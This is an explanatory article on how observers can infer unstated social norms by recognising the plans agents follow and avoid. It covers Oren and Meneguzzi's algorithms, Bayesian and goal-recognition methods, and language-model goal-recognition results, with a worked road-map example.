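# Inferring Norms by Recognising the Plans Agents Follow and Avoid

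## The problem of learning unstated rules by watching

Norm identification is the task of working out a society's rules by observing its members, without being told the rules. The term comes from research on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that studies groups of interacting agents, whether programs, robots, people or a mixture. Some authors call the same task norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection. One family of methods uses planning. The observer works out what the agents are trying to achieve, lists the ways they could have achieved it, and then looks for those that nobody takes, those that everybody takes, and those that draw punishment.

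### Why a newcomer may have to infer the rules

According to Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, early work on agent societies mostly relied on human designers to write the norms. This works in a closed system, but in an open one agents join and leave freely, and a newcomer's designer may not know the system exists.

Telling a newcomer a society's norms can fail for several reasons, which *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) lists. Sending the norms may take more bandwidth than is available. The newcomer and the society may have no common vocabulary in which to state them. The norms may be implicit, so no list exists, and because norms change, any list goes out of date. Some of the existing agents may be malicious and might lie. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu,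 Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) adds that a designer cannot foresee every norm an agent will encounter, partly because a society's norms may shift as its membership does.

People often have to learn unstated rules by watching others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new employee's first day in a care home. The employee has to pick up unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing the residents, when it is all right to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. A care robot working there would have to learn them too.

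A newcomer can also learn unstated rules by asking about them, or by breaking them and seeing what happens. Asking requires someone who knows the rules and will answer honestly, and each mistake may bring a penalty. Watching avoids both problems but has many of its own.

### Norms, plans and goals

*Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes a newcomer to a virtual restaurant who sees other guests arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and depart. Waiters expect a tip in the United States but not in New Zealand, and the newcomer does not know whether they expect one here.

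A norm is a rule of a society that obliges or prohibits something and that agents can break. A guest can leave a restaurant without tipping, so a rule that guests must tip can be a norm. A locked kitchen door is not a norm, because it is a physical obstacle that guests cannot violate in this way. An obligation is a norm that requires something to happen while an agent carries out a given task, such as tipping during a restaurant visit. A prohibition is a norm that forbids something during the task, such as smoking at the table. A violation is an act, or a failure to act, that breaks a norm.

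A sanction signal is an observable act of disapproval or punishment that may follow a violation, such as a waiter yelling at a guest who has left no tip. An observer can often recognise such a signal without knowing what it is about. In an example from Cranefield and colleagues, a bystander who sees a policeman hand somebody an infringement notice can tell that there has been a violation, but not which one.

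A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about, which for the guests is a meal. A plan is a sequence of actions, or of places visited, that achieves the goal; "order, eat, pay, tip, depart" is one plan and "order, eat, pay, depart" is another. The plan library is the set of plans that the observer assumes are available to members of the society. A run is one observed sequence of actions or states from a start to a goal, so each guest's visit is one run.

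In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, first presented at a workshop in 2013, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) write a norm as $X_y\,z$. Here $X$ is $O$ for an obligation or $F$ for a prohibition, $y$ is the task during which the norm applies, and $z$ is the state or subtask that must, or must not, occur during that task. In their example, a traveller going from Aberdeen to Paris is under a rule against passing through London, written $F_{travel(X,Y)}\,at(london)$. The subscript limits the prohibition to travelling, so someone who spends the day at home in London does not violate it.

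Savarimuthu and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that researchers disagree about where a convention ends and a norm begins. Their own test is whether people sanction violations. An observer who sees only well-behaved agents cannot apply that test. Oren and Meneguzzi accept that, as a result, some of the "obligations" their method finds may be informal habits.

### The trace a norm leaves

A norm rules out some of the plans that would achieve a goal. If guests must tip, "order, eat, pay, depart" still gets them a dinner, but guests who respect the norm don't use it. An observer who knows which plans would work and which ones guests use can look at the difference.

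An observer needs to know both the plans agents follow and the alternative plans they avoid. An alternative plan has the same start and goal as the observed plan, but the agent did not take it. A missing act is informative only when it belongs to a plan that would have worked. For example, nobody in a restaurant juggles the plates, but the observer learns nothing from this because juggling does not help anyone get dinner. Alternative plans give the methods most of their power, but also cause most of their problems.

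Agents can break norms, so a norm seldom removes forbidden plans from the record completely. The compliance rate is the probability that an agent restricts itself to plans that break no norm. A rate of 1 removes the forbidden plans entirely, while a lower rate only makes them rarer than they would be without the norm.

An observer therefore has three kinds of evidence.

The plans agents follow are the most plentiful evidence about norms. If a compliant agent follows a plan, nothing in it violates a norm, so an observer can infer that its steps are permitted. A step that appears in many observed plans may also be obligatory.

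The plans that agents avoid suggest what is prohibited. One guest not smoking is very weak evidence of a ban, but two hundred guests not smoking in a place where smokers usually would is fairly good evidence. The observer must know the agents' goals and have the right plan library, because otherwise it cannot tell which plans they avoided.

Punished plans are the most direct evidence of a norm, but this evidence has gaps. The waiter's yell does not reveal the reason for it, and for an obligation the reason is something that did not happen. Savarimuthu and colleagues, in the 2010 paper, name this as the main difficulty in identifying obligations. A signal may also have nothing to do with a norm, if the person shouting is malicious or is defending a private value. Punishment may come too late for an observer to see it, as with the speeding fine that Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2009)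 mention in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, which reaches the driver a couple of days afterwards. Norms that people follow more consistently also produce less of this evidence, because there are fewer violations to punish.

Current AI systems have trouble learning norms from how others behave. Li and colleagues placed language models in small simulated communities, each governed by one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queuing in a particular shape. Agents could break the norm, but the sanction was a red X that everyone could see on them for one time step. The model had 200 steps to pursue its own errands and watch the others, at least one of whom broke the norm. The researchers then tested it on new errands in which the shortest path always broke the norm. The best model finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. The models sometimes corrected themselves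 after being sanctioned, but they made poor use of the other agents' behaviour and the sanctions those agents received.

### Ten trips from H to M

In an invented example, travellers go from a town H to a town M by one of three roads. A norm prohibits the bridge for this journey, written $F_{travel(H,M)}\,at(B)$ in Oren and Meneguzzi's notation. An observer knows the map and has watched ten trips, but does not know the norm.

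| Road | Plan | Trips observed |
|---|---|---|
| via the centre, C | H, C, M | 5 |
| via the east road, E | H, E, M | 4 |
| via the bridge, B | H, B, M | 1 |

The plan library has three plans, and the ten runs contain one violation. Suppose for now that the observer records only the routes, not any reactions to them.

We can safely conclude that all three roads are passable, since somebody used each of them. The bridge has therefore not collapsed, and people avoid it for some other reason. A rule requiring travellers to go via C, or one requiring them to go via E, is also unlikely, because about half of the trips or more would violate it.

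Any further conclusion depends on the observer's assumptions. An observer who believes that nobody ever breaks a norm has to conclude that the bridge is allowed because one traveller used it, and so wrongly infers that nothing is prohibited. If the same observer assumes that whatever always happens is obligatory, they would also decide that travellers must visit H and M. Travellers always visit both only because the journey begins at one and ends at the other.

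An observer who allows for violations will notice that the bridge got one trip where an even split would have given it about three. How surprising is that? If each traveller picked one of the three roads at random, with equal chances, the probability of seeing at most one bridge trip in ten would be

$(2/3)^{10} + 10 \times (1/3) \times (2/3)^9 \approx 0.10.$

The observer had no reason to suspect the bridge beforehand, so the relevant probability is that at least one of the three roads gets one trip or none, which is about 0.31. Ten trips are weak evidence, and a careful observer would treat the prohibition as possible and keep watching.

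Watching more trips would show whether travellers avoid the bridge, but not why. The bridge may charge a toll, be full of potholes, or be the long way round. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) treats norms and desires as competing causes of the same action, and takes a norm to be an influence that the people in a given setting share. This helps to separate norms from private taste, since ten strangers who stay off the bridge are better evidence of a norm than ten trips by one commuter who dislikes heights. But it does not separate a norm from a toll, which everybody also shares. Oren and Meneguzzi avoid this problem by assuming that the observer already knows about things like tolls and potholes, and lacks only the norms.

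An observer who is sure that a norm exists may still not know which one it is. On this map, "never visit B" and "do not go to B straight after H" rule out the same single plan. If the east road closed, "do not take the bridge" would have the same effect as "go via the centre", so the observer could not tell a prohibition from an obligation. Cranefield and colleagues make this point with a four-node graph that has only two routes. The ambiguity is harmless to a newcomer who only wants to get to M without trouble, but it matters on another map.

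If a bystander shouts at the traveller on the bridge, the evidence for a rule against using it becomes much stronger, although the shout could have been about the traveller's speed. An observer who relies only on sanctions has that one event and learns little from the nine quiet trips, while one who relies only on routes can use all ten trips but cannot rule out the toll as the explanation.

### How the methods developed

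The sanction-based work came first. In 2009 Savarimuthu and colleagues, at the University of Otago in New Zealand, simulated a park in which some agents dropped litter and a few others scolded them. An observing agent calculated how often each sequence of events occurred shortly before a scolding, then asked a neighbour whether its best guess was right. The 2010 paper used association rule mining, a technique that searches records for events that tend to occur together, to find the tipping obligation. The 2013 paper applied the technique to prohibitions. In the same years, the EMIL project studied how agents recognise norms from commands, evaluations and prevailing behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues object that this approach requires an observer who can already interpret normative statements.

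In 2013, Oren and Meneguzzi proposed an observer that learns norms from agents who comply, without needing to see anyone sanctioned. It compares the plan each agent followed with the plans the agent could have followed. In unpublished work, they had tested a version on a simulated road network where every driver complied. It found the prohibited and obligatory places, but it also inferred many false obligations when it had observed only a few runs. A variant that tolerates violations keeps counts for every possible norm, which Cranefield and colleagues later judged to need too much memory in any domain of reasonable size.

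Researchers from both lines then collaborated on *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015), a two-page abstract that proposed combining sanction signals with knowledge of plans. The full paper of the same title followed in 2016. Their observer starts from a list of candidate norms and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new data, to update the odds of each candidate against the hypothesis that there is no norm. In the abstract, the researchers worked with almost 2,000 candidates on a single graph.

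The next limitation was that somebody had to write out the full list of candidate norms beforehand. Cranefield and Dhiman removed that requirement in 2021. They specified a grammar that can generate norms of any length, then used a random search to find norms that explain what a simulated robot arm did with a set of coloured blocks.

Later work has not settled on one kind of evidence. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) had agents learn norms from one another without sanctions, but noted that sanctions, where they exist, both reveal a norm and give a reason to obey it. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Norm Mining, Identification, and Detection* and found gaps in how well the methods scale and adapt, and in whether they work outside simulations. One research question in *What if Pinocchio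 Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is how to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces, the case Oren and Meneguzzi set out to handle in 2013.

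## Working out the plan behind observed actions

In the road example, the observer knew that all ten travellers were going from H to M. Usually an observer sees only the actions and has to infer their purpose. Plan recognition means inferring an agent's plan and goal from its observed actions, while goal recognition means inferring only the goal. Oren and Meneguzzi's method begins with plan recognition, and they note that the quality of the norms it finds depends strongly on the recogniser's accuracy.

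### Task networks

Oren and Meneguzzi use a hierarchical task network (HTN), a standard format in automated planning, to describe what agents can do. The state of the world at any moment is a set of facts, such as "the traveller is at H". A primitive action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can do it, and effects, which are facts it adds to or removes from the state. For example, a traveller must be at H to go from H to C, and afterwards is at C and no longer at H.

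A method is a recipe for one larger task. It lists the smaller tasks that make up the larger one, any order they must follow, and the conditions under which the method works. One method for travelling abroad is to buy a ticket, get to the airport and fly. Getting to the airport is also a task with several methods, such as cycling, driving or taking public transport. A planner keeps replacing tasks with smaller ones until only primitive actions remain, and this sequence of actions is the plan.

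The result is a tree with two kinds of branching. An agent needs only one method for each task, but must do everything in the method it chooses. The tree stores a plan library compactly because a few methods at each level combine into many plans.

On the road map, the task travel(H, M) has three methods, one for each road, and each method consists of two primitive actions. The bridge method is "go from H to B, then go from B to M". The tree matters because a norm applies only during its task, so an observer who sees a person on the bridge has to know whether that person is travelling from H to M or went there to fish.

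### Recognising a plan by parsing it

A parser uses a grammar to work out which words in a sentence form phrases and how the phrases fit together. In a context-free grammar, every rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. A method similarly replaces one task with a sequence of smaller tasks. Planning therefore resembles generating a sentence from the top down, and recognising a plan resembles parsing a sentence that somebody else has produced.

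Oren and Meneguzzi illustrate this with a grammar of five rules, each of which gives one way of replacing a task:

| Rule | Task | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T_1$ | $T_2$, then $T_3$ |
| Second | $T_1$ | $T_2$, then $T_4$ |
| Third | $T_2$ | $a_1$, then $a_2$ |
| Fourth | $T_3$ | $a_3$ alone |
| Fifth | $T_4$ | $a_4$, then $a_5$ |

Each $T$ is a task and each $a$ is a primitive action. The overall task, $T_1$, has two methods because two rules apply to it. Every other task has one method. The grammar can therefore produce only two strings, $a_1a_2a_3$ and $a_1a_2a_4a_5$.

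Suppose an observer records $a_1a_2a_4a_5$. Only the third rule produces $a_1a_2$, so the agent began with $T_2$. Only the fifth produces $a_4a_5$, so the agent went on to $T_4$. The second rule combines $T_2$ and $T_4$ into $T_1$, which completes the parse and shows that the agent carried out $T_1$ by its second method. For $a_1a_2a_3$, the same procedure gives $T_2$, then $T_3$, then $T_1$ by its first method.

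An observer that has seen only $a_1a_2$ knows that the agent is doing $T_2$ as part of $T_1$, but cannot tell what comes next until it sees the third action. If the observer records $a_1a_2a_5$ as a complete run, the parser finds nothing, because no plan in the library produces that string.

Task networks closely resemble grammars, but unlike a grammar rule, a task-network method can leave the order of its subtasks open and may have preconditions that restrict it to some states. Parsing techniques therefore need some adaptation.

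Oren and Meneguzzi also simplify the recognition problem by treating it as keyhole recognition, in which the agent is unaware of the observer. A traveller who knew about the observer might take the lawful road only because someone was watching. They also assume that agents do not interfere with one another, since interference can make an agent prefer one plan to another even without a norm. If traffic jams the bridge every morning, travellers will avoid it, and the method would treat this as a sign of a prohibition.

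They also assume that the recogniser returns exactly one plan, which is a strong assumption when the evidence is ambiguous. Somebody who leaves H for C may be going to C or passing through it on the way to M, and both plans fit the library. The method would treat whichever plan the recogniser returned as fact. It reduces this problem by taking complete runs as input, so the observer sees where the traveller ended up. Oren and Meneguzzi leave partly observed runs for future work.

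Later work on task networks has tried to represent this uncertainty. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) turned recognition over a task network into a planning problem, but its recogniser also returned a single solution. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, point out another problem with this recogniser. Suppose a cook chops an onion, then picks up a plate before going on with the soup. If no method for making soup includes the plate, the recogniser rules out soup, however well the other actions fit.

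Zhang and colleagues give every goal a probability instead. In their model, an agent first chooses methods, favouring those that take less effort, then picks at random among the actions possible at each step. The agent may be only partway through the plan when observed. The probability of a goal depends on how likely this process is to produce the observed actions. An extension gives some probability to goals that do not explain every action, so the plate no longer rules out the soup. The researchers report better recognition than the earlier method on two benchmarks.

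### Recognition without a stored library

A parser can recognise only the plans in its library. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a description of the available actions, the starting state and a list of possible goals. A planner can then construct plans for each goal as needed. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, written in 2009 and published in 2016) shows how to translate a library into a planning problem, so recognition with a library becomes a special case of this approach.

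For each goal, the 2009 test uses a planner to find the lowest cost of any plan that achieves it, then the lowest cost of any plan that achieves it and includes the observed actions in the right order. The test keeps the goal only if the two costs are equal, which means an agent pursuing that goal could have taken the observed actions without adding to the cost of its plan.

In one example, an agent is rearranging a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, take R off E, and pick up T. Each word needs at least 14 moves. A plan that includes the three observed moves still needs only 14 for "tray" but more for the other two, so the goal must be "tray".

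This test assumes that agents never waste a step. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of an agent that wanders across a grid towards one of six places without taking a shortest path to any of them. The 2009 test would reject all six goals. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability, which depends on a difference between two costs:

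$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})$

Here $G$ is a possible goal and $O$ is the sequence of observed actions. $c(G,O)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes those actions, and $c(G,\bar{O})$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not. The difference is large when the observed actions would be an expensive way to reach $G$, and negative when avoiding them would be expensive. The model then sets

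$\dfrac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,\Delta(G,O)}$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that stands for how sensitive agents are to cost. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

$P(O \mid G) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,\Delta(G,O)}}.$

Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each goal. The recogniser needs two planner runs per goal and can use any ordinary planner. For the wandering agent, with equal priors, three goals tied for the highest probability after three steps, and the true goal alone had the highest probability after eleven.

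In tests on block words with 20 possible goals, an optimal planner always ranked the true goal among the most likely, but it took about 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A greedy planner took under a minute, but it ranked the true goal among the most likely in only 73% of problems, even when every action was visible.

The formula also uses a shortcut that matters for norms. It compares only the lowest-cost plan of each kind, regardless of how many plans there are. If the three roads from H to M cost the same, the lowest-cost plan through C costs as much as the lowest-cost plan that avoids it. The difference is then 0, so the formula gives the trip through C a probability of 1/2, but a traveller who chose evenly among the three roads would go through C only a third of the time.

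### When a norm hides the goal

All of these cost calculations assume that agents would take the lowest-cost plan if they could, but agents who obey a norm often do not. The observer therefore needs to know the norm to recognise their goal correctly, but is trying to recognise the goal in order to find the norm.

An invented example on the road map shows how badly this can go. Suppose, for this example only, that the roads differ in length and run both ways. The trip from H to M is 5 long over the bridge and 8 by either of the other routes. The centre, C, is 5 from H and 3 from M. The observer does not know that the bridge is forbidden to people travelling from H to M. A law-abiding traveller sets out for M through the centre. The observer has seen only the first leg, from H to C, and considers two possible goals, M and C.

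| Possible goal | Cheapest plan with the leg from H to C | Cheapest plan without it | Difference | Likelihood when $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (true) | H, C, M: 8 | H, B, M: 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| C (rival) | H, C: 5 | H, B, M, C: 8 | −3 | 0.95 |

The formula gives a likelihood of $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.047$ for M, the right goal, and $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.953$ for C, the wrong one. The observed behaviour is about 20 times as likely under C as under M. If the observer initially thought the two goals equally probable, the probability of M drops to about 0.05. Only an observer who already thought M more than about 20 times as probable as C would still favour it.

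The 2009 test does worse. It removes M from the list because the cheapest way to M costs 5, while the cheapest way that includes the observed leg costs 8. It still rejects M even if the observer sees the traveller complete the journey to M. It then rejects C too, since nobody going to C would continue to M and come back, so no goal remains. With the 2010 formula, once the traveller has gone on to M, the difference is still 3 for M but rises to 6 for C, and the probability of M climbs back to about 0.95.

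Mistakes of this kind also distort the evidence about the norm. If the observer saw only the first leg of each of the ten trips, the recogniser would misclassify the five trips through the centre as trips to C, but correctly classify the four eastern trips and the one bridge trip as trips to M. The bridge would then account for one in five of the trips apparently heading for M, instead of one in ten. This makes the prohibition harder to detect, because the lawful trips through the centre are left out while the violation is still counted.

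If the observer knew that travellers from H to M may not use the bridge, the lowest-cost permitted alternative to the centre would be the east road, at a cost of 8. The difference for M would be 0, its likelihood 0.5, and its probability about 0.34. The observer would still consider C more likely, which is reasonable after a single leg, but would no longer dismiss M.

Some recognisers avoid this problem. A parser that uses a plan library ignores costs, so it treats the lawful detour like any other plan, provided the detour is in the library. It still cannot tell a trip to C from the first half of a trip to M. Zhang and colleagues' recogniser falls in between, because it favours low-cost methods but lets the researcher define cost. If cost is the number of subtasks, the three roads are equal. If cost is distance, with a sensitivity of 1, the model predicts that about 91% of travellers to M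 will take the bridge, and the problem returns.

Another approach is to learn how agents actually behave. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, list social norms among the reasons people deviate from optimal behaviour. In their example, someone always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although heading east would be just as quick. When this person heads east, a recogniser that assumes only efficiency cannot tell whether they are going to the grocery or to work. One that has learned from their earlier walks can infer that they are probably going to work.

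Elhadad and colleagues' method, GRAIL, trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each possible goal by imitating recorded trips to that goal, then scores a new trip against every policy. In a test on a small grid with two goals, agents consistently preferred one of several equally short routes, and the recogniser received the first 20% to 40% of each trip. GRAIL reached the maximum F1 score of 1.0 (F1 combines precision and recall). The comparison method, which learned efficient routes by trial and error, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance.

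The test used detours that added no distance, so it is weaker evidence about a lawful route that is longer. GRAIL should handle such a route in principle, because it copies the recorded trips whether or not they were efficient. However, it needs recorded trips for every goal, and the goal of each trip must be known. A newcomer to a society may have no such records. GRAIL also learns to follow a norm without identifying it. The learned policy would go round by the centre, but the observer would still have to find out whether the agents did so because of a rule, a toll or a preference for the centre.

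The remaining option is to infer goals and norms together. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* compared its full model with versions that left out either desires or norms, and neither reduced version could account for people's inferences. On the road map, a joint observer would compare "going to C, no norm" with "going to M, bridge forbidden" and use evidence from other trips to choose between them. The observer then doesn't need to know the goal before inferring the norm, or the norm before inferring the goal, but has more combinations to consider.

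Plan recognition can also help predict who is about to break a known norm. In *Prognostic normative reasoning in coalition planning* (2011), Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues designed an assistant for people planning aid deliveries in a conflict zone, where convoys needed an armed escort in certain areas. The assistant infers the planner's goal, predicts the next steps, and checks each predicted state against the rules. If it predicts with probability 0.8 that a convoy will soon be in an unsafe area and nobody has arranged an escort, it requests one. If the request fails, it warns the planner. Oh and colleagues contrast this with existing systems, which detected violations only after they happened.

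### Goal recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Recognition by planning requires someone to specify the actions, their preconditions and their effects, which is a lot of work in a realistic setting. Some recent recognisers are designed to reduce this work. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) trains neural networks on unstructured data instead of using a hand-written model. The networks learn efficient behaviour for each goal, so a lawful detour should still mislead them. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) is designed to make adding goals easier. Its network learns to place runs with the same goal close together and runs with different goals far apart, and can then take on a new goal from a single example run.

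Language models are another possibility because they already contain much knowledge about what people do and why. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them without giving them examples or training for the task. The tests used 15 to 246 problems at each setting in four standard planning domains, including block stacking and package delivery. Problems had about 14 possible goals on average, and the model saw between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions.

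They compared the models with a conventional method that uses landmarks, the actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. Both kinds of recogniser can return several goals as equally likely, and an answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among them. Accuracy is therefore best read alongside precision, which falls as a recogniser returns more goals.

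| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small open model, appears to beat the landmark method when few actions are visible, but partly because it returned about five goals at a time, while the landmark method returned one or two. With every action visible, the two performed nearly the same. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, improved steadily but did poorly on long plans. In the dock-worker domain, where plans averaged about 52 actions, it found the true goal in only 54% of problems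 even with every action visible. Qwen often returned an empty or badly formatted answer.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have enough domain knowledge but have trouble combining a growing list of observations. Their prompt may explain some of this trouble. It required the scores before the explanation, and it did not state that actions could be missing from the record, which led some models to treat an incomplete plan as impossible. They have not yet run the obvious next experiment of asking for the reasoning first.

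The models also received a lot of help, since each prompt contained a full description of the actions, the starting state, the possible goals and the observed actions in order. A newcomer to a society would have to find all of this elsewhere. These planning domains also don't test whether a model would recognise a lawful detour. A language model might recognise one in a restaurant because it has read about restaurants, but it could not have read about the bridge at B.

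Most recognisers still take a fixed list of goals as input. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that instead keeps a set of possible goals in ordinary language, updates it from what a person does and says, and asks a question when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. This restores the newcomer's option of asking, though about a goal rather than a rule. Most people find it easier to state a goal than to list the norms they follow while pursuing it.

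## Comparing the plan taken with the plans not taken

Once the observer knows which plan produced a run, it can compare that plan with the others that would have reached the same goal. Oren and Meneguzzi set out this comparison in three algorithms. Algorithm 1 assumes that nobody breaks a norm. Algorithms 2 and 3 work together to allow for violations, counting evidence instead of treating each observation as final.

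All three algorithms are short enough to run by hand on the ten trips from H to M. Algorithm 1 does well until somebody uses the bridge. The results of the other two depend on how one corrects a mistake in the published pseudocode.

### Norms within a task

In the notation $X_y\,z$, the task $y$ is the norm's context, and the condition $z$ can be a task or a state. A task occurs within $y$ if the agent performs it as part of $y$, at any depth in the task network. A state occurs within $y$ if the agent enters it while performing $y$.

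The observer can therefore write the rule about the bridge in more than one way. $F_{travel(H,M)}\,at(B)$ prohibits the state of being on the bridge, while $F_{travel(H,M)}\,go(H,B)$ prohibits the task of going there from $H$.

The context separates evidence about different tasks, so a person's trip to the bridge to fish is no evidence about what people may do on the way to M.

Work on norms usually lets the context be any logical condition on the state of the world, such as the road being icy. Oren and Meneguzzi allow only tasks as contexts. They argue that this restriction excludes no norm their algorithm could detect, because the plan library determines every state an agent can pass through. A society may still have norms that the algorithm could not detect.

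The notation can also express more general norms than the algorithms produce. The rule against passing through London, $F_{travel(X,Y)}\,at(london)$, has variables in its context, so it covers every journey. A recogniser returns particular journeys, such as Aberdeen to Paris, and none of the three algorithms merges what the observer has learned about several journeys into one rule. A newcomer who has learned to avoid the bridge on the way to M would have to learn this again for the next town, or generalise without help from the algorithms.

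### Algorithm 1: when nobody breaks a norm

Algorithm 1 maintains a set $potO$ of potential obligations, a set $potF$ of potential prohibitions, and a set $notF$ of prohibitions that the observer has ruled out. At the start, $potO$ contains every obligation that the notation can express, and the other two sets are empty. The algorithm then uses evidence to remove obligations from $potO$ and add prohibitions to $potF$.

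The observer then goes through the runs one at a time:

1. The plan recogniser returns the plan behind the run, with its tasks and subtasks.
2. For each task in the plan, the observer lists every subtask the agent performed and every state it passed through. Any of these might have happened because of an obligation, so the matching obligations go into a temporary set, $pO$. None of them can be prohibited, since nobody breaks a norm, so the matching prohibitions go into $notF$.
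3. A planner generates every other plan with the same start and the same goal. Whatever appears in one of these plans but not in the agent's own might be something the agent avoided because of a prohibition. The matching prohibitions go into another temporary set, $pF$.
4. The observer updates the two main sets:

$potF \leftarrow (potF \cup pF) \setminus notF$

$potO \leftarrow potO \cap_t pO$

The first update adds the new suspicions and then deletes anything already ruled out. The second keeps only the obligations that the latest run also met. It uses a context-sensitive intersection, $\cap_t$, which compares obligations only if they belong to a task that came up in the run and keeps the rest. If the observer next watches someone go from H to C to shop, the obligations for the journey from H to M are therefore kept, whereas an ordinary intersection would delete them all.

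Suppose the nine lawful trips from H to M come first, starting with one via C and one via E, and the bridge trip comes last. The table lists the places in each set after each stage. The context is always $travel(H,M)$, and the starting point counts as a place visited.

| Stage | Potential obligations to visit | Potential prohibitions on visiting | Prohibitions ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | H, C, E, B, M | none | none |
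| After the first trip via C | H, C, M | E, B | H, C, M |
| After the first trip via E | H, M | B | H, C, E, M |
| After all nine lawful trips | H, M | B | H, C, E, M |
| After the trip via B | H, M | none | H, C, E, B, M |

After one trip via C, the list of inferred norms is mostly wrong. It makes C compulsory and prohibits both of the other roads, because an agent following those norms would make the same trip. The first trip via E rules out the obligation to visit C and the prohibition on E, which leaves the prohibition on B, the true norm. The observer has found it without seeing anyone break it or be punished for breaking it.

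Mistakes about C and E should not last long. If lawful travellers chose between the two roads by tossing a coin, the chance that the first $n$ of them all took the same road would be $2^{1-n}$, which is 1/16 after five trips and 1/256 after nine.

The algorithm also returns prohibitions on the two legs of the bridge route, $go(H,B)$ and $go(B,M)$. Each rules out the same plan as the prohibition on B.

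### The obligation to arrive

The obligations to visit H and M also remain candidates, though both are false. Every plan for the journey includes both places, so no number of trips can rule them out.

This happens because the algorithm compares what agents did with what they could have done when inferring prohibitions, but considers only what they did when inferring obligations. Behaviour can reveal an obligation only if agents could have reached their goal without meeting it. Guests can get dinner without tipping, so repeated tipping is evidence of an obligation, but travellers to M have to arrive there to reach their goal, so their repeated arrivals are not.

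Oren and Meneguzzi recognise the problem and plan to test a filter that removes potential obligations that agents met because they had no alternative. Such a filter would delete the obligations to visit H and M on the road map but keep the obligation to tip in the restaurant.

The worked example in their paper does let an alternative plan affect obligations, but in the wrong direction. An agent carries out a task $t_1$ through the primitive tasks $t_3$, $t_4$, $t_6$, $t_7$ and $t_8$, and the observer also considers one other plan for $t_1$. In the example, this second plan adds potential prohibitions on $t_9$ and $t_{10}$, as the algorithm does. It also prunes some of the potential obligations, which no line of Algorithm 1 does.

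This pruning would be harmful. Suppose a town really did require travellers to go via C. The first lawful traveller goes H, C, M, and the alternative via E does not include C. If the observer dropped the obligation for that reason, it would discard a true norm after one trip, because of a plan the traveller had avoided to comply with that norm. The pseudocode is a better guide here than the example.

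### One trip over the bridge

The tenth traveller uses the bridge. Step 2 puts the prohibition on B, which is the true norm, into $notF$, and step 4 removes it from $potF$. It can't come back, because nothing leaves $notF$. If the next thousand travellers all avoided the bridge, each observation would add the prohibition to $pF$, and the update would delete it again each time.

It does not matter when the violation happens. Had the bridge trip come first, the prohibition would never have reached the list at all.

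A single violation also eliminates an obligation. The first guest who leaves without tipping removes the obligation to tip from $potO$, and it cannot return because $potO$ can only shrink.

Lazzarin (2013), in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis that Oren supervised, makes the same criticism of an earlier version of the algorithm, and adds that it can lose a prohibition even when the observed agents do nothing wrong. If the recogniser mistakes a lawful trip for a trip over the bridge, the prohibition disappears just as permanently.

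Watching longer makes this worse. Suppose the compliance rate is 90%, and a traveller who ignores the norm is equally likely to take any of the three roads. Each trip then has a 1 in 30 chance of using the bridge. The prohibition has about a 71% chance of surviving ten trips and about a 3% chance of surviving a hundred. The observer needs many trips to rule out false norms, but each trip could also rule out a true one.

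### Algorithms 2 and 3: counting for and against

Oren and Meneguzzi's remedy is to give every possible norm two counters, one for evidence that the norm exists and one for evidence against it. Algorithm 2 calls Algorithm 3 to update the counters for each run, and then decides which norms to return.

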